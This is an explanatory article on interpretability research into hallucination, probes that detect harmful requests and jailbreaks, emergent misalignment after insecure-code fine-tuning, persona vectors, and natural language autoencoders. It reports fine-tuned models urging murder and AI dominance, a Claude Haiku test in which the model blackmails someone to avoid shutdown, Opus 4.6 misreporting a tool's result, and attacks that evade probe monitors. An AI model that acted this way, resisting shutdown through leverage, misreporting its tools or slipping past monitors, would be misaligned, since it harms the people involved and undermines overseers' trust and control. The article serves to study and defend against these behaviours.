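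Familiarity does not fully explain these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two candidate scientists. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. One GPT model's error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as between a scientist and an award. Familiarity may therefore influence whether a model answers at all, while associations influence which wrong answer it gives. The Karpathy example is consistent with this, since he is associated with deep learning.

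The mechanism may also be more complicated in other models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish models, could distinguish familiar names from real but unfamiliar ones almost perfectly. But familiarity was not the same as getting the facts right, and the signal was spread over many attention components. Of the 20 most informative components for each of four kinds of name, only one or two were common to all four.

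Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found almost the reverse order of events in ten open models. They used questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information, and measured

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest logit of any token that would begin an answer and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ the highest of any that would begin an admission of ignorance. If these are 8 and 7, then $\Delta$ is 1 and the model leans towards answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases, and it was wrong for over a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

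The researchers then split $\Delta$ into contributions from each component. Components that favoured answering generally acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. In Claude, by contrast, declining was the default and a familiar name had to suppress it. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different models and different reasons for not knowing. In both, the model has some internal sign that it should decline, but other signals outweigh it.

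### Why training produces guessing

These studies do not explain why training leaves models so ready to guess. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offered a mathematical explanation in September 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that pretraining leads to false statements even when the training text contains none. They compared writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones, and proved that

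$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false. The sorting error, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$, is how often the model's own probabilities misclassify statements drawn from an even mix of true and false ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.003. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, at least 19.7% of the birthdays it writes will be false.

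Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts like this, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might rate it below an answer containing falsehoods.

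They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, while the guess with a 20% chance is worth −7.

The proof about pretraining holds under its assumptions. The claim that benchmarks keep models inventing facts is plausible but less certain, because the researchers did not train models under both scoring rules and compare them.

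Scoring can explain why a model tends to guess, but not why Claude guessed about Karpathy and declined to guess about Batson, since guessing had the same advantage in both cases. The "known answer" features can explain that difference, but not what in training made them respond to a familiar name when the model didn't know the requested fact. To reduce guessing, a developer can change the scoring and retrain the model, while an operator with a finished model has to work with its activations.

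### Reading activations with a linear probe

An operator can use a linear probe to look for signs of an invented name in a model's activations. For an activation list $h$, the probe estimates the probability that the name is invented as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled examples. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

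Suppose $w$ is (1.5, −0.5, 1) and $b$ is −2. If the activations at one name are (2, −1, 0.5), then $w \cdot h$ is 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4, and the probe gives a probability of $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, that the name is invented. Activations of (0.5, 1, 0.25) at another name give $\sigma(-1.5)$, or 18%. Real activation lists have thousands of entries, but the model has already computed them, so the probe adds almost no computation.

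In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. To get labels, they had models write long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet check each item by searching the web. Every token in an item received the item's label, but often only part of an item is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". The training therefore also rewarded the probe for giving a high score to a single token in a false item.

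They compared the probes with three measures of uncertainty:

- perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own chosen token a low probability
- entropy, which is high when many next tokens were plausible
- semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers differ in meaning as well as in wording

The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen invented item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. Training the LoRA probe also makes small changes to the model itself.

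| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The advantage was clearest in long answers. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, entropy did slightly better than the linear probe.

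A probe with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. In long factual answers, the linear probe caught 65% of invented items at a threshold that also flagged 10% of real ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 items were invented, the probe would flag 65 of them along with 90 real ones. Some of the probe's measured errors may be labeling mistakes, since a human checker agreed with Claude's labels in only 84% of 50 cases.

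Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model and substitute "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, the answers the model still gave were more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers concluded that the probes were not ready for production.

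The method also misses false links between real things. Claude's answer about Karpathy named a real person and a real paper, so it contained no invented name to flag.

### Probes for harmful requests

Probes can also detect what a user is asking for. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to identify harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Many of the prompts included jailbreaks, instructions designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The researchers compared linear probes on the raw activations with probes on sparse-autoencoder features, and tested both on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data.

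The DeepMind researchers expected the autoencoder features to do better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. But the linear probe had an AUC of over 0.999 on the new jailbreaks, and the feature probes did worse. A probe using a single feature could not fit even the training examples well. A probe using about 20 features could, but it transferred less well to the new prompts. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did slightly worse, so the autoencoder had lost some relevant information. This was one of the results that led DeepMind to change its research priorities, which a later section describes.

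The comparison slightly understates the value of autoencoders, because the researchers had used them to clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of examples responded to question marks, which showed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without this cleaning, a linear probe might have learned to treat questions as harmless.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes under the conditions of a commercial product instead of on short test prompts. They trained the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google drew on their results for the probes it now uses in public versions of Gemini. Checking every conversation with a second language model can double an operator's costs if that model is as capable as the first. A probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model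 monitor.

Operators can also combine the two, using the probe for clear cases and a language model for the rest. For example, they might pass prompts that the probe scores below 0.2, block those above 0.9, and send the others to the language model. One combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

Simple probes failed on long prompts. A standard probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and the rest of the prompt's tokens score −1. In a 40-token prompt, the average is 2, which indicates harm. In a 10,000-token prompt, it is −0.99, and the probe misses the request. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82% of harmless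 long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues' preferred design takes a weighted average of the token scores in each ten-token window, then uses the highest average. The table compares error rates. The rewritten attacks were harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro worked into a story.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
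| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Probe with windows | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The windows largely solved the problem of length, even though the researchers had trained the probe only on short prompts. Training an attention-based probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The probe handled changes in the kind of attack less well, still missing many attacks that developed over several turns and nearly half of the rewritten ones. An operator therefore can't assume that a probe's accuracy on familiar attacks will hold once attackers adapt to it.

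### Information that the model does not use

Smith and colleagues labelled a prompt as harmful even when the jailbreak got Gemma to comply. The probe still identified almost all the harmful prompts, so Gemma's activations contained information about the harm even when the model did not refuse.

This is possible because training fits the probe's weights to the labels, regardless of what the model's later layers do with the information the probe reads. Those layers may not use it, or stronger signals may outweigh it. Obeso and colleagues also found that their probes could flag invented names in text written by a different model, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the probe's own model. The activations of a model that is only reading a text can't have caused the inventions in it, so the probes may partly detect that a name looks implausible, whatever caused it to be written.

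To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the output changes:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

In the earlier example, $w \cdot h$ is 4 and $w \cdot w$ is 3.5, so the new activations are about (0.29, −0.43, −0.64). The probe now gives every name the same score, $\sigma(-2)$ or 12%. If removing the probe's direction changes which questions the model declines, and removing a random direction does not, the model was using the information. If nothing changes, the model probably wasn't using it, but may hold the same information elsewhere.

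Nguyen and colleagues used a small classifier to read the contributions of components they had linked to declining to answer. The classifier decided correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, against 69.2% for the models' own preferences, so the models held useful information that their decisions did not fully reflect. The models did use some of this information. When the researchers switched off the components that favoured declining, 17.1% of decisions changed from declining to answering, and 7.8% changed the other way.

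Strengthening those components cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless refusals of answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. The separate classifier reduced needless refusals to 12.7%. For this task, an operator would do better to read the signal and decide outside the model whether to answer than to amplify the signal.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a model by altering its activations can suppress refusals to answer as easily as produce them. This is a security risk, because anyone able to change the activations could remove the safeguard. The paper also warns that a system that declines whenever a name is unfamiliar will answer fewer questions about little-known people and places, even when the model has the facts.

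## Why training on insecure code made a model hostile in general

Some faults affect a model's answers on almost any subject, unlike a hallucination, which is usually a mistake about a particular fact. In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to recommend murder and assert that AI should enslave humans. They named this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model's behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended, and here the conflict spread far beyond the training task. A longer account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* the following January.

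### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each training answer was only code, with a security flaw and no comment. In one example, the user wanted to copy a file, and the code also let everyone on the computer change the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of test tasks.

The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with programming, and the original GPT-4o judged the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. When a user said they were bored, for example, the fine-tuned model suggested looking for expired medicines that could make them feel woozy. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same training, and weaker models hardly ever did. However, the researchers had selected these eight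 questions. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was 6%, according to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

To find out what in the data mattered, Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of control model:

- on secure code
- on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching
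- on answers that complied with harmful requests

None of the control models became misaligned in the same way. The teaching control is the most informative because it used the same code and changed only the reason for writing it. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the answers probably mattered as well as their content. The insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests, so they had not simply lost their safeguards.

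Other researchers got misalignment rates of up to 40% by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Results from the teaching control have been less consistent. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

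### Comparing the model before and after training

In June 2025, OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first reproduced the effect with incorrect advice in eight fields. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance, for instance, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. They then compared activations before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing:

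1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations, which gave them 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
3. They artificially strengthened each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most affected misalignment.
4. They read the passages that activated those ten most strongly.

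The most influential feature ranked tenth by increase in activation. It responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In chat data, it responded to jailbreaks in which users told the model to play a character without rules. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

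Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the features of characters who would give such answers, because this lowers the loss. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model does too.

### Steering in both directions

To test whether the toxic persona feature caused the misalignment, Wang and colleagues used steering, which adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations $h$:

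$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value pushes the model away from the direction. Suppose $h$ is (1, 2) and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), so the activation along $v$ is $h \cdot v = 2.2$. Steering with $\alpha = 5$ changes $h$ to (4, 6) and raises the activation to 7.2, while $\alpha = -5$ lowers it to −2.8.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Subtraction removed almost all the misalignment in the insecure-code model, but not in a model trained on bad legal advice. Because strong steering can make a model write nonsense, the researchers used the strongest setting at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

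In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one "harmful jailbreak persona" feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. About a fifth of the features they selected could cause misalignment. Features picked at random from those that had increased most almost never did, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general.

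### Early warning and repair

The toxic persona feature could reveal a problem before ordinary tests did. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 75% of the code or 25% of the health advice was bad. The feature's activation had already risen substantially when only 5% of the answers were bad and the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Its increase also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

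This was an easy case because the researchers already knew what the fault looked like and had prompts that revealed it. When they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. An investigator who didn't know about the fault could therefore have found these features by reading the list, but would still have needed to work out which ones mattered.

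Training the misaligned model on only 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to about zero. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%, although this model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. An operator could have retrained the model either way without knowing about the toxic persona feature, which is more useful for noticing that a model needs retraining.

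### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, give developers a simpler way to find a direction. The method needs only a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The model answers the same questions under system prompts that encourage the trait and under others that discourage it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

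$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

If two sycophantic answers have activations of (4, 1) and (2, 3), their average is (3, 2). If two candid answers have activations of (1, 2) and (1, 0), their average is (1, 1). The persona vector is the difference between these averages, (2, 1). Averaging over many answers should cancel out differences in subject matter and leave the difference in the trait.

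An operator monitors a model by measuring how far its activations $h$ extend along the vector $v$, which is $h \cdot v / \|v\|$. In the example, this averages 3.6 for sycophantic answers and 1.3 for candid ones. A rise during a conversation, or from one model version to the next, is a warning sign.

Developers can screen training data in the same way. They compare the score for each training answer with the score for the answer the model would have written itself. If the training answers average 3.6 and the model's own average 1.3, training on that data will probably make the model more sycophantic, even if no single answer looks suspicious.

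Persona vectors can also prevent a model from developing a trait. During fine-tuning, developers add the vector for the unwanted trait to the activations at one layer, for every token. They then remove it before deployment, as *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes. Because the vector already makes the bad training answers more probable, training does less to build the trait into the parameters. Without the vector, the model should show less of the trait than it would have after ordinary training.

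Some traits are much easier to steer than others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the differences between pairs of answers point in similar directions. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering increased hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did, but was 40 to 60 points worse than prompting at making a model play Marie Curie or a doctor. A single direction may be enough to produce a general tendency but not everything that makes up a specific character.

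### Side effects

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also preserved safety. They fine-tuned three open models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination while adding the matching persona vector at various strengths. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points across those strengths.

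The method suppressed the traits only partly. Without steering, the fine-tuned models scored 89% to 100% on the trait they had learned. At the highest strength, they still scored 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for hallucination. It also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| Model and trait | Attacks that succeeded without steering | At the highest strength |
|---|---|---|
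| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% |

The hallucination data had probably weakened the models' refusals, so the large drops may mean only that steering limited that damage. For sycophancy, scores on different safety tests moved in opposite directions on the same model. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes are uncertain, but a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the large ones.

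Steering a finished model also has drawbacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the hallucination vector at the highest strength reduced the coherence score to 40%. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven kinds of side effect in two Gemma models and found that they generally grew as steering became more effective. No steering method gave a better overall trade-off than writing the desired behaviour into the prompt.

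### Finding the features behind a bad answer

Model diffing can miss the cause of a behaviour because the features that change most may not be the ones that affect it. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature's activation had risen and how well the feature steered the model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) describes a more direct approach that needs only one model.

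They had a misaligned model answer the same prompt several times and collected pairs of good and bad answers. For each feature, they then estimated how much less probable an answer would become if the feature returned to its average level:

$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the activation on the prompt, and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g$ measures how the answer's loss changes with the activation. Suppose feature A is 6 above its average with a gradient of −0.05, while feature B is 2 above its average with a gradient of −0.5. A scores 0.3 and B scores 1.0, so B matters more to the answer even though A is further above its average. Subtracting the good answer's score from the bad answer's score removes what the two have in common.

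Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of answers to try this on a model that had become misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. The top 100 features it found included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 found by model diffing. They repeated the test on a model that validated users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature ranked first both times, though a developer might have treated the two faults as unrelated. This feature, which they called "provocative", responded to emotionally charged political writing. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%.

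Anthropic found in 2026 that a feature's connections to later features also help predict whether changing it will steer the model's output. Two features in one of its models responded to the word "green". When the prompt asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second left the answer unchanged. The second feature was connected to later features for writing colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the prompt asked for the code for green.

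Anthropic then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked which one in each would change an answer. On a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and 1 means it always came last, Opus scored 0.45 with the usual descriptions, hardly better than chance. Adding the connections improved this to 0.36. The connections were also informative in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on it, and only that one made the model blackmail someone when strengthened.

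### Whether the persona feature is the usual cause

The earlier caution about strong interventions also applies to steering, because a feature that can produce a behaviour may not be what normally produces it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examined directions that make a model perform simple word tasks and found that they were much larger than the natural changes in activation. In a Qwen model, three directions meant for other purposes had at least as much effect as the intended one when scaled to the same size.

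Subtracting a feature from a misaligned model is better evidence, since the behaviour should weaken if the feature was contributing to it. But the result can mislead if steering subtracts too much. In the earlier arithmetic example, steering with $\alpha = -5$ lowered the activation from 2.2 to −2.8 instead of to zero. The model may then behave well because steering pushed it towards an opposite character, not because the original cause is gone.

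The two tests also give different results in some models. Vetter and colleagues found that the features best at causing misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B did not consistently suppress it across models trained on different kinds of bad advice. Strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened sometimes suppressed it very well. In Llama, strengthening a feature for the model describing itself as an assistant cut misalignment after training on bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* likewise found that such features became less active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice and were causally linked to aligned behaviour.

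The toxic persona feature probably contributed to the insecure-code model's misalignment, because it became more active and subtracting it almost removed the behaviour. It is a less complete explanation for the model trained on legal advice. Wang and colleagues also found that different training data activated different mixtures of persona features. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features could cause factual errors.

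### Why narrow training spreads

The persona account treats each training example as evidence about the character the model is playing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. An assistant that inserts security flaws unasked is more likely to be malicious than one that writes good code.

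A calculation with invented numbers shows how the teaching control fits this account. Suppose a model initially gives a 1% probability to a malicious assistant and 99% to a careful one. The malicious assistant inserts a flaw 80% of the time, and the careful one does so by mistake 1% of the time. After one flawed answer, the probability of the malicious assistant is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 45\%$$

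If the user asked for insecure code, both assistants would provide it equally often, so the probability would stay at 1%. Training does not literally do this calculation, but it could have a similar effect.

Nadaf's experiments support the idea that the structure behind this general misalignment exists before the harmful fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers preceded by system prompts that described the speaker as reckless or cautious, and found a small set of directions in its activations that separated the two across four subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random ones made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions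 affect only its spread to other behaviour.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also produced misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained, and Wang and colleagues did so in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model becomes worse at keeping different characters apart. To test this, the paper suggests training on harmful data while preserving the model's ability to imitate other characters. If the assistant still became harmful, it could have shifted to a worse character without losing that ability.

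Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close 822 prompts were to the harmful training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Rewriting the training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

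Li and colleagues also found that a misalignment direction from one model didn't always work in another. They identified the direction in a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on insecure code, then removed it from a version trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing its own direction lowered them to 1.3%.

These results are strong evidence against a single "evil" switch that works the same way in every model and on every prompt. They fit a weaker persona account, in which training makes a bad character more likely mainly in situations like those in the data. Distance predicts where the misalignment will appear, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on flawed code becomes malicious instead of merely careless. The persona account does explain this, although part of its support comes from the teaching control, which did not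 hold up in Nadaf's smaller model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of misalignment, including studies of this kind, need stronger causal evidence before people use them to decide on deployment or regulation.

Even while the dispute is unsettled, an operator can act on the distance result by testing a fine-tuned model on prompts that resemble its training data. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as Python code made all their insecure-code models more misaligned, including some that had seemed normal when answering the same questions in plain English.

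## Why Claude answered an English prompt in Russian and ignored a tool's result

Researchers have to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features themselves. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that instead describes a model's activations in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) demonstrates the method on two faults that Anthropic had found in Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored what a tool returned and reported a different result.

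### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes one list of activations, $h$, in the place where a word's numbers would normally go, and writes a description, $z$, in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor gets only this description and tries to compute the original activations from it. Training reduces the average squared error between the two lists:

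$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each. To judge the result, researchers compare this error with $E_0$, the error from always guessing the average activations, $\bar{h}$:

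$$\text{variance explained} = \frac{E_0 - \mathcal{L}}{E_0}, \qquad E_0 = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2$$

If $E_0$ is 0.5 and the descriptions reduce the error to 0.15, they explain 70% of the variance.

A copy of the model writes nonsense when it gets activations in place of a word, unless it is first trained to handle them. For this initial training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off text snippets at random places and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations at that point, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. After this step, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Opus saw only the text, so its summaries were only guesses about what the activations contained.

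The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement because its output is sampled words. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activations $h$, and each description $z$ gets a reward of $-\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$, where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, training makes the first more probable and the third less. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial style helps keep the text readable. After training, the autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

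### The reply in Russian

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, the safety report on the model, gives one of the prompts. A distressed user wrote in English at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and an early version of Opus replied in Russian.

The verbalizer's descriptions pointed to a cause earlier in the message than "vodka", the word that seems the obvious cause. The message began "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here". At "next", the description already included "the text opens with Russian", and at "sitting" it included "broken English, likely translated from Russian". The model's activations at these words could not depend on "vodka", because a language model processes text from left to right and "vodka" came later. A sparse-autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne",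 the model still answered in Russian, so "vodka" was not necessary for the switch, although it may have made the switch more likely.

The researchers then searched the readings from five conversations in which Opus had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, references to the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while references to other foreign languages were rare, so the verbalizer was not just mentioning foreign languages at random. But because all five conversations ended in a switch, they can't show how often the model made a similar guess about a user and still replied in English.

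Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the supervised fine-tuning data because the guess was so persistent and rested on such slight cues. If someone had translated Russian users' prompts into English but left the answers in Russian, a model trained on many such pairs could lower its loss by detecting traces of Russian in the English and answering in Russian. The researchers later found training data of exactly this kind.

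Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), states outright that this data caused the switching. That is probably right, since the researchers predicted an unusual kind of error and then found it. Retraining a copy of the model without the mismatched pairs would test this more directly.

A model could also plausibly hold information about a writer's native language that it doesn't normally report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-8B English essays by native speakers of nine languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from readings of its own activations than from the essay itself.

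Investigators may not have needed the readings to find the faulty data. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Such a guess takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to start with one. The readings still added evidence that a guess could not provide, that the model was representing the user as Russian.

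### The tool result that Claude left out

In the second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its system prompt indicated that the user couldn't see tool outputs, but also instructed it to report results accurately.

The cause matters because a model that deliberately misreports its tools is more dangerous than one that relies too much on its own arithmetic. Deception was a serious possibility at first, since features related to bugs and deception were active in the conversation. But an attribution graph suggested that Opus had relied on its own arithmetic. It had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and an "ends in 91" feature was active at that point. When Opus wrote its report, attention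 brought in both this earlier answer and an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output, and the earlier answer had more influence.

The readings fitted this account: they described Opus as using an answer it had already computed, and mentioned deception only from the misreported number onwards. Just after "491", one reading was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had Opus write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" A plan to deceive should have left signs before the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy as it gave the answer and had not planned to mislead anyone.

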